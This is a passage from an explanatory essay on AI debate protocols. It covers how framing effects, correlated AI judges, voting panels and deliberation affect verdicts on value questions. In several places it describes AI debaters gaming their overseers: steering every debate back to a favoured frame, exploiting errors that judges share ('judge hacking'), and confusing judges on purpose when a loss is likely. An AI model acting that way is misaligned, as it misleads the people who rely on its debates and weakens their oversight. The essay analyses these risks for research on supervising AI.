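For the disease problem, the four descriptions could give lives saved, deaths, both with lives saved first, and both with deaths first. Using each description in two orders makes eight debates. Suppose the judges weigh outcomes as in the 600-lives illustration and stick with the first description they read. If the sure program saves 250 people, they prefer it under every description. Even if one judge voted the other way for an unrelated reason, the test would accept the sure program by 7 to 1. If it saves 200 people, the judges prefer it in the four debates that start with lives saved and reject it in the four that start with deaths, so the vote is 4 to 4 and the test reports the result as frame-dependent.

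The threshold determines which mistakes the test makes. The table shows how often the test would accept either answer in eight debates, assuming the verdicts are independent.

| What determines the verdicts | At least 6 of 8 | At least 7 of 8 | All 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance, with each answer equally likely | 29% | 7% | 1% |
| 80% of judges favor one answer under every description | 80% | 50% | 17% |
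| 90% of judges favor one answer under every description | 96% | 81% | 43% |
| Three descriptions always favor one answer and the fourth always favors the other | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Two descriptions always favor each answer | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Each description appears in two of the eight debates, so a threshold of six would accept a verdict that one description reverses every time. Seven is the lowest threshold that prevents this, but it withholds an answer half the time when 80% of judges agree regardless of the wording. A threshold of eight would reject most verdicts that 90% of judges support.

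Eight debates are also too few to explain a split. A result of 4 to 4 could mean that the wording changed people's minds, or that the judges are evenly divided whatever the wording. If the four debates that began with lives saved all went one way and the four that began with deaths all went the other, random disagreement would be an unlikely explanation, because it would produce that pattern in only about 3% of 4-to-4 results. If each group split 3 to 1 in opposite directions, the pattern would be almost no evidence that the wording mattered. The label "frame-dependent" is therefore provisional after eight debates.

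To separate framing from noise, researchers need to repeat some debates without changing the description. *More or Less Wrong* (2025) distinguishes general sensitivity to prompts, which makes an AI model's answers unstable, from framing effects, which push them in a particular direction. *The Silent Judge* (2025) measures framing effects with a "verdict shift rate", the share of verdicts that flip when two labels are swapped. When the labels presented one piece of writing as new and the other as old, the rate on one set of texts was 16% for GPT-4o and 4% for Gemini. After subtracting the changes expected by chance, *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found that the median AI judge from 2026 changed 9.7 verdicts in every 100 across twelve tests of bias.

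The eight verdicts may not be independent either, particularly if copies of the same AI model produce all of them. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small AI models as judges, gives a formula for how shared errors limit the value of extra votes. Applied to K verdicts that each favor an answer with probability p, and that have an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the average is

p(1 − p)[1 + (K − 1)ρ] / K.

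The average of eight verdicts with a correlation of 0.3 is only about as precise as the average of 2.6 independent verdicts. Shared quirks could then produce a lopsided result much more often than the table suggests.

The test is affordable for important questions. Liu and colleagues paid each judge $4.50 for about 15 minutes, so eight judges would cost $36 and take two hours in total. A designer could stop as soon as each answer had two verdicts, because neither could then reach seven of the eight. If the verdicts were coin flips, the test would end after about five debates on average. Estimating what share of judges favor an answer, to within 10 percentage points, would take nearly 100 debates. That is practical with AI judges but expensive with people.

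One person can't replace the eight judges, because someone who remembers the first version may repeat their earlier answer to be consistent, or notice the reframing and answer differently. Carro and colleagues (2026) gave each human judge a single debate for this reason. Psychologists who test framing on the same person can put the two versions in separate sessions, as *Extending decision making competence to special populations* describes, but that only weakens the memory. An AI judge can avoid the problem if each debate goes to a fresh copy of the model, which hasn't seen the others.

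The repeat test is limited to questions that other people can answer. Eight strangers could help decide whether a city should adopt a health program, but they can't say how much a particular family should care about a parent's garden. A split among the strangers would be a warning to the family that the question is sensitive to wording, but agreement wouldn't show that the family's own verdict was stable.

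#### What the repeat test can miss

Somebody has to decide which descriptions are equivalent, and this can be debatable. *DeFrame* (2026), which proposes a way to reduce framing effects in AI models, pairs two questions about a grandson and grandfather trying to book a cab. The positive version asks who was giving the other a chance to learn how to use the phone, and the negative version asks who was not comfortable using it. A reader could think these questions have the same answer but ask different things. In a harder case, from the disease problem, each person has a one-in-three chance of survival under either program if nobody knows who will be saved. That description is accurate, but it omits that under the gamble everyone lives or dies together. If the test included this description and the verdict changed, a debater could fairly argue that the judge had lost relevant information.

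A designer could generate the descriptions more systematically. *FramingQA* (2026) presents a benchmark that puts each question to an AI model under opposed framings, in many phrasings and in plain and negated forms, across law, medicine, finance and robotics. But each framing names either the correct answer or a wrong one, so some carry a false assumption. They are good for testing whether a model resists a leading question, but they are not equivalent descriptions. Value questions also have no correct answer from which to build such framings.

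Emphasis frames are a bigger problem because they have no neutral version. An experimenter could start four debates with the risk of falls and four with the parent's wish to stay at home. If the two sets reached different verdicts, the family would learn that the decision depends on which consideration comes first. Each opening may contain a good reason, so it would be wrong to dismiss the difference as an effect of wording. The test can still measure this sensitivity, but it can't show whether the judge should ignore it.

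A verdict can also pass the test and be arbitrary, as with coherent arbitrariness, because the eight debates share everything that the designer didn't think to vary. For example, they might all compare the nursing home with living alone and leave out the option of hiring a live-in carer. The judges also make a choice in every debate, so the test would miss a reversal like the one in the highway safety experiment, which appeared only when people filled in a missing number instead of choosing. In a better version of the test, some judges would say how much of one value they would give up for another.

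Training creates a further difficulty because the test fixes only the initial description. A's debater could learn to bring every debate back to lives saved, and if it were the more vivid speaker, A might win all eight. The verdict would look independent of framing because the same frame had won every time. Holding debaters to the assigned description, perhaps with a slant scorer like the one in *JANUS*, would help, but they could then compete through emphasis. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) gives a general reason to expect this: optimization pressure concentrates an AI system's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Debate already shows signs of this. Carro and colleagues cite work by Wells and others in which training against a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematics but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge.

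Designers can make this harder by keeping the test descriptions secret and changing them often. They could also train an attacker. Buhl and colleagues suggest holding one debater's behavior fixed while training the other to find flaws that a human judge might miss, and *Can we trust the judge?* proposes adding models of human cognitive bias to that training. For the repeat test, designers could reward the attacker for finding an accurate description that reverses an accepted verdict. If a well-trained attacker kept failing, that would be much better evidence than agreement across four descriptions the designer thought of.

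### Allowing "no settled answer"

All of these checks need a defined result for verdicts that fail. The protocol could let the judge or the test return "no settled answer" instead of a winner.

In factual debates, letting judges decline to answer can make their remaining verdicts more accurate. Human judges in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* gave their confidence with each answer. In debates where the judge only read the transcript, discarding judgments with less than 75% confidence left 65% of the questions, and the judges were right on 94% of those.

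Confidence is a poor signal of frame-dependence. Two people may choose different programs with equal confidence because one read about lives saved and the other about deaths. Confidence can also rise without a gain in accuracy. When a single AI consultant argued for one answer in Carro and colleagues' 2026 study, the human judges' average confidence rose from 57% to 73%, while their accuracy fell from 51% to 49%. Disagreement between debates that describe the same choice differently is a better reason to withhold a verdict than a single judge's doubt.

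The "no settled answer" option can also give a debater who expects to lose a reason to confuse the judges. Suppose a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and "no settled answer" 0. A debater who expects to win only 20% of the time has an expected reward of −0.6, so it would do better to confuse the judges until their verdicts split. The problem gets worse if designers treat "no settled answer" as a win for whoever defends the current situation. With a threshold of seven out of eight, the debater for keeping the parent at home would then need only two favorable verdicts, while its opponent would need seven.

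The protocol also needs a fallback. Waiting is often sensible when its drawbacks are small, because the family can gather facts, visit the nursing home and ask the parent again. But waiting has consequences too, so a debate could list it as an option, as decision aids do, and have the judge compare it with the other options before anyone relies on it.

In the disease problem, waiting would be much worse than choosing either program, because all 600 people would probably die. A judge who can't settle on a program may still prefer either program to waiting, whatever the wording. The protocol should then report a clear preference for acting but no settled preference between the programs, and pick one by a rule fixed in advance, such as a coin flip. That will seem a strange way to make such a grave decision, but it at least prevents the debater who described the programs more effectively from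 deciding the outcome.

The nursing home decision may be harder, because the family might not agree that both choices are better than waiting. If the hospital is discharging the parent on Friday, the family could look for a choice that is easy to undo, such as a month's trial stay while they keep the house. This preserves their options, but it gives the parent a month to get used to the nursing home, and by the end of it the family may be comparing those options with a new reference point.

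## Training judges, using panels and letting judges deliberate

A developer could also keep the debate the same and change how it is judged, by training the judges, having several of them vote, or letting them discuss the question before deciding. Each approach has improved people's or AI models' answers to factual questions in at least some experiments. But when judges of a value question all respond to the same description, they can agree with one another and still be influenced by it.

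### Training against bias

Irving and Askell hoped that training would produce better judges, but skills learned in one area often don't transfer to others. Weather forecasters give accurate probabilities for rain but are overconfident about general knowledge, and physicians are as sensitive as patients to whether a treatment is described by its survival rate or its mortality rate. Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*, cite both findings as reasons for past pessimism about training, but they got better results themselves with a single training session.

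They ran two experiments, each with about 240 people who finished the session. Some watched a half-hour video about three biases and how to counter them. Others played a computer game for about an hour. In the first game, players search for a missing neighbor and judge evidence along the way. After each level, they learn how biased their choices were, see suggested remedies such as considering other explanations, and get practice questions.

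The first experiment covered the belief that one is less biased than other people (the bias blind spot), the habit of explaining behavior by character instead of circumstances, and confirmation bias. The second covered judging probability by resemblance to a stereotype, assuming that others share one's own feelings, and anchoring. The table shows how far the average bias score fell.

| Experiment | Training | Immediately | At follow-up |
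|---|---|---|---|
| First | Game | 46% | 35% (8 weeks) |
| First | Video | 19% | 20% (8 weeks) |
| Second | Game | 32% | 24% (12 weeks) |
| Second | Video | 26% | 19% (12 weeks) |

The first game also reduced three forms of confirmation bias that it didn't cover, and that improvement was still present two months later. However, neither experiment had an untrained group, so some of the gains could come from taking similar tests more than once. About a fifth of the participants skipped the follow-up.

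Sellier and colleagues (2019) later tested the training outside the laboratory. They gave 290 graduate students a game-based session against confirmation bias, either before or after an unannounced business case in one of the students' courses. The case was modeled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. Students who trained before the case were 29% less likely to choose the inferior solution that confirmed the initial hypothesis. They were also more likely to choose the best solution, which PsyPost's *rewiring decision making* takes as evidence that training doesn't simply make people overcorrect. But this is one field experiment, and the course schedule determined which students trained before the case.

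Framing was not among the six biases, but some of the training might still help a judge in a debate about values. Less anchoring could make a judge's stated tradeoffs depend less on the first number they hear, and a smaller bias blind spot could help the judge accept that a strong feeling came from the word "saved". Neither experiment shows that a trained judge would choose the same program when the description changes from "200 saved" to "400 die".

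Training against framing would also be harder to design. The games gave players feedback on their answers, which Morewedge and colleagues suspect is why they generally worked better than the videos. But a trainer who sees someone choose the sure program can't tell whether the wording caused that choice. Showing the same person both descriptions might only teach them to repeat their first answer, so a test of the training would need a separate group of trained judges for each description.

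Prompting people when they choose may reduce framing effects more than a course does. In *Framing Effect Debiasing in Medical Decision Making* (2008), Almashat, Ayotte and colleagues had people list the advantages and disadvantages of each treatment before choosing, and the framing effect disappeared. Query theory could explain why, since making the list leads people to look for reasons that the description would otherwise keep them from considering. But Schwitzgebel and Cushman also told their philosophers to consider both sides, and that didn't help. It may matter whether people write the reasons down. A debate already gives judges written reasons for both answers, but the debaters, not the judges, choose those reasons.

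### What a majority can and cannot correct

If one judge is unreliable, several might do better. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that when each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and their errors are independent, a majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. This is the jury theorem. For seven judges who each have a probability p of choosing an answer, a majority chooses it with probability

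P = Σ C(7, k) pᵏ(1 − p)⁷⁻ᵏ, with k running from 4 to 7,

where C(7, k) is the number of ways to pick k judges out of seven.

A value question may have no right answer for the majority to approach. A panel can instead aim for the answer that most judges would give when nothing slants the description. Suppose each judge has a 60% chance of choosing the nursing home under those conditions, and a vivid account of the parent's garden lowers every judge's chance to 40%.

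| Judges | Majority for the nursing home, no slant | Majority for the nursing home, shared slant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 7 | 71% | 29% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

Adding judges to a panel makes its verdict worse when the same frame has moved them all, and it enlarges small framing effects. The corrected average that McDonald and colleagues estimated for moral judgments was equivalent to about 9 in 100 people changing sides. If that lowers each judge's chance of choosing one side from 54.5% to 45.5%, the chance that a panel of seven chooses that side falls from about 60% to 40%. A larger panel would also look more trustworthy, because repeating the vote with new judges and the same description would rarely change the majority.

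A panel is more useful if its members don't all read the same description. Suppose one description raises the chance that a judge chooses the nursing home from 60% to 80%, and another lowers it to 40%. If all seven judges read the first, the majority chooses the nursing home 97% of the time. If they all read the second, it does so 29% of the time. If four read one and three read the other, the figure is 79% or 66%, depending on which description has the extra judge. Both are fairly close to the 71% for a panel with no slant. This works only because the two descriptions shift the probability by equal amounts in opposite directions, which a designer can't assume.

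A panel of judges who react differently to the same words would help in a similar way. Since the word "tax" affected only Republicans, a panel with members of both parties would be harder to sway with it than a panel of Republicans. But a mixed panel offers little protection against a description that affects nearly everyone.

### Why more AI judges may add little

AI judges are cheap enough to use in large panels, but they tend to make the same mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured this with juries built from a single model. It gives each question its own probability q that a judge gets it right, drawn from a beta distribution:

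q ~ Beta(ps, (1 − p)s), where s = 1/ρ − 1.

Here p is a single judge's average accuracy and ρ is the correlation between the judges' errors. When ρ is close to 1, q is nearly always close to 0 or 1, so the judges are either all correct or all wrong. Predictions of these juries' accuracy were typically off by 8 or 9 percentage points when they assumed the judges' errors were independent, and by less than one point when they allowed for the correlation.

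On one benchmark, the correlation between judges was at least 0.94 for juries of Qwen3 models and about 0.7 for juries of MiniMax models. With a correlation of 0.7, seven judges who are each right 60% of the time reach a correct majority about 60% of the time, so the six extra judges add almost no accuracy. With a correlation of 0.3, they reach a correct majority only 63% of the time, compared with 71% for independent judges.

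Mixing models doesn't fully solve the problem, since the mixed juries in the same study also did worse than independent judges would have. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested a panel of three general-purpose models on 83 questions that a cheaper, specialized judge had confidently got wrong. The panel's median verdict matched that judge's wrong answer on 82 of them. Some of the reference answers might be mistaken, but the models plainly weren't a useful check on one another.

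No comparable correlations exist for framing, but Wang and Zhang's voting experiment gives some idea of the danger. A panel of Mistral's models would have voted unanimously for one option under one wording and unanimously for the opposite option under the other.

An AI debater could also learn to exploit errors that judges share. Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) call this judge hacking in *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols*. According to Carro and colleagues, they show that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win, and argue on theoretical grounds that diverse juries could reduce the risk. They also predict that a jury with shared biases would preserve its majority's error however many judges it had. On this view, the important measure is how a panel does against the worst claim a debater could find, which may be much worse than how it does on average. The argument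 is about dishonest debaters, but a truthful debater looking for the most persuasive description would have the same incentive to find a weakness the whole panel shares.

### Panels of people and panels of AI models

Carro and colleagues (2026) tested several kinds of panel on questions about science and technology, such as whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. They collected 507 human judgments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing answers, and people gave their answer before and after reading the debate.

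| Who decided | Before debate | After debate | After deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 41.3% | 57.6% | – |
| Majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |
| Individuals in discussion groups | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |

Weighted voting had the best result in the table, but most of the gain probably came from the debate rather than the voting. Participants didn't actually vote. Instead, the researchers combined the answers of people who had judged alone with the answers that people in the discussion groups gave before any discussion. Individually, these people were right about 61% of the time after reading a debate. Taking a simple majority improved on this by only about one percentage point, and weighting answers by confidence improved on it by about four.

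Weighting votes by confidence helped because confident people were more often correct. Of those at least 75% confident after the debate, 74% were right. On a value question, weighting could instead give more influence to judges who became most certain because of a word like "saved".

Groups of two to four people talked for 3 to 10 minutes with a neutral coordinator, and their accuracy barely changed. Among people who deliberated with two AI models instead, accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could be due to chance. The conversations were short and everyone had already read a debate on the question, so people may have had little new to tell one another.

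AI judges who deliberate can abandon correct answers more often than wrong ones. Carro and colleagues gave AI judges either a true or a false background belief, then had them read a debate and deliberate. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a lone judge with the correct answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while a lone judge with the wrong answer gave it up 17.7% of the time. Panels of seven showed the same pattern (16.5% against 8.6%). When the panel had to agree, more than half of the judges in the minority switched, and the panels' accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%.

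In panels of seven judges that mixed different models and personas, 11.1% of correct minority judges gave way, compared with 27.8% of incorrect ones. The difference in panels of three was too small to be sure of. Deliberation raised the accuracy of the mixed panels of seven from 58.3% to 64.3%, but it didn't help the uniform panels. Since the mixed panels varied both models and personas, it's unclear which helped. Carro and colleagues didn't test voting in mixed panels, the combination the jury theorem supports.

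All of these questions had correct answers, which is why phrases like "correct minority" make sense. Carro and colleagues considered subjective questions but decided against them for this study, because a change in the judges' views would not show that their judgment had improved. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), asks whether pooling, confidence weighting and discussion would make human ratings better for training AI. It too assumes that each AI output has a quality that someone could know in theory.

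That assumption is in tension with other work from the same institute. In *AI alignment is a human problem* (2026), Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list "biased and context-sensitive judgement" and "plural and contested values" as separate bottlenecks in human supervision. A panel can reduce random errors in judgement, but when values are contested, a majority only shows which side has more members on the panel. In *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a workshop proposal, Voudouris and another group of colleagues go further and deny that human values are a coherent, unchanging target.

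### Deliberation and the structure of preferences

A majority vote on values can also fail in a way that no single judge's mistake explains. Suppose three judges rank the vacation destinations as follows:

- Ana: Alaska, Bali, Hawaii
- Ben: Bali, Hawaii, Alaska
- Cleo: Hawaii, Alaska, Bali

Two of the three judges prefer Alaska to Bali, two prefer Bali to Hawaii, and two prefer Hawaii to Alaska. Every destination loses to another, so the winner depends on the order in which the judges vote on the pairs.

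Such cycles can't occur if an odd number of judges have single-peaked preferences. Preferences are single-peaked if the options can be placed along one line so that each judge has a favorite point and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction. The judges can favor different options, but they must see the options as differing along the same dimension.

*Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) tested whether deliberation produces this kind of agreement. It used data from Deliberative Polls, in which a random sample of people answer a survey, read balanced briefing materials, discuss the issues in moderated small groups, question experts and take the survey again. For each issue, the researchers calculated the largest share of participants whose rankings fitted a single line. That share tended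 to rise after deliberation, and it rose more on issues that had received little public attention and among people who seemed to have deliberated more effectively. Participants generally didn't come to agree on the answer, so consensus doesn't explain the rise.

This is good evidence that deliberation organizes preferences, but weaker evidence that it uncovers them, as the vacation example shows. Suppose the three judges talk about temperature for an hour and come to see the options as a line from cold to hot, with Hawaii in the middle. Ana still wants Alaska most, but now ranks Hawaii above Bali because it is less hot. Hawaii then beats both other options.

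Now suppose they talk about how adventurous each trip would be, and place Alaska between familiar Hawaii and distant Bali. This time Ben changes his mind. He still wants Bali most, but now ranks Alaska second. Alaska then beats both Hawaii and Bali.

| What the judges discuss | Option in the middle | Who changes their ranking | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | Nobody | None (a cycle) |
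| Temperature | Hawaii | Ana | Hawaii |
| Adventure | Alaska | Ben | Alaska |

Neither discussion changes any judge's first choice, and both leave the panel with orderly preferences, but the topic discussed determines which option wins. A debater who could get the judges to talk about temperature would help them think clearly and would also help Hawaii win.

The larger gains on less familiar issues fit this account. People who have thought about an issue for years probably already have a way of organizing it, while people new to it may take one from the briefing or the conversation. Constructed preferences are also most likely on these less familiar issues. Everyone in a Deliberative Poll usually reads the same briefing, so we can't tell from an increase in structure whether a different but equally balanced briefing would have produced a different line.

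### Groups that become more extreme

Deliberation can also push a group further in the direction it already leaned, which psychologists call group polarization. For *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007) brought together small groups in liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs to discuss climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. After talking, the liberal groups became more liberal and the conservative groups more conservative. Views within each group also became more alike, even when members answered in private.

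One explanation is that people mostly argue for the side they lean toward, so everyone in a like-minded group hears new reasons to go further. People may also adjust their views to fit in. A shared frame could start the same process in a group with no political leaning. If every judge has read about lives saved, query theory predicts that they will all think first of reasons for the sure program, and the discussion would then begin with those reasons.

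Discussion can move mock jurors far from the dollar amounts they first favored. In *Deliberating About Dollars* (2000), Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman had hundreds of six-person juries agree on punitive damages. In 27% of the juries, the final award was at least as high as the highest amount any member had favored beforehand. People tend to agree about how badly a company behaved but have little idea how many dollars it should pay for that behavior, so the amount is easy to shift, as it was for the groups that bid to listen to an unpleasant noise.

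Better-designed discussions can avoid polarization. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes a Deliberative Poll that brought more than 500 American voters together for a long weekend in 2019. Democrats and Republicans moved closer on many of the issues that divided them most, and came to dislike each other less. A control group that didn't attend helps rule out events in the news as the cause. But Fishkin developed the method, and people who accept an invitation to spend a weekend discussing politics may be unusually willing to listen.

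The Colorado groups were like-minded and had no one presenting the other side, while the Deliberative Poll mixed people with opposing views and gave them balanced material. An AI debate would supply the opposing arguments, so even a like-minded panel would hear both sides. The panel might still spend most of its discussion on the side it preferred.

### Whether discussion removes the frame

The most direct evidence comes from the political scientist James Druckman, who found in 2004 that discussion reduced framing effects much more among people who had read different frames than among people who had all read the same one. This fits the calculations for panels, since a group can correct for the effect of a description only if someone in it has seen the problem described differently.

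Judges who agree after deliberating might have noticed that the descriptions are equivalent, set both aside and decided on other grounds. Or they might have settled on one description together and forgotten the other. Either way, the original difference between the frames would disappear from the results. Researchers could distinguish the two cases by running many mixed groups on the same question. If the groups had set the descriptions aside, most should reach similar verdicts. If each had adopted its most talkative member's preferred description, the groups would agree internally but differ from one another.

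A preference that a group builds through discussion may still be worth having. Three siblings deciding about a parent's care have to live with the result and keep dealing with each other, and a choice they can all explain is probably better than one that two of them imposed on the third. But if they all read the same debate before talking, their agreement isn't much evidence that the debate was fair. They could learn more about its fairness if one sibling read about the risk of falls first, another read about the parent's wishes first, and each wrote down a choice before anyone spoke.
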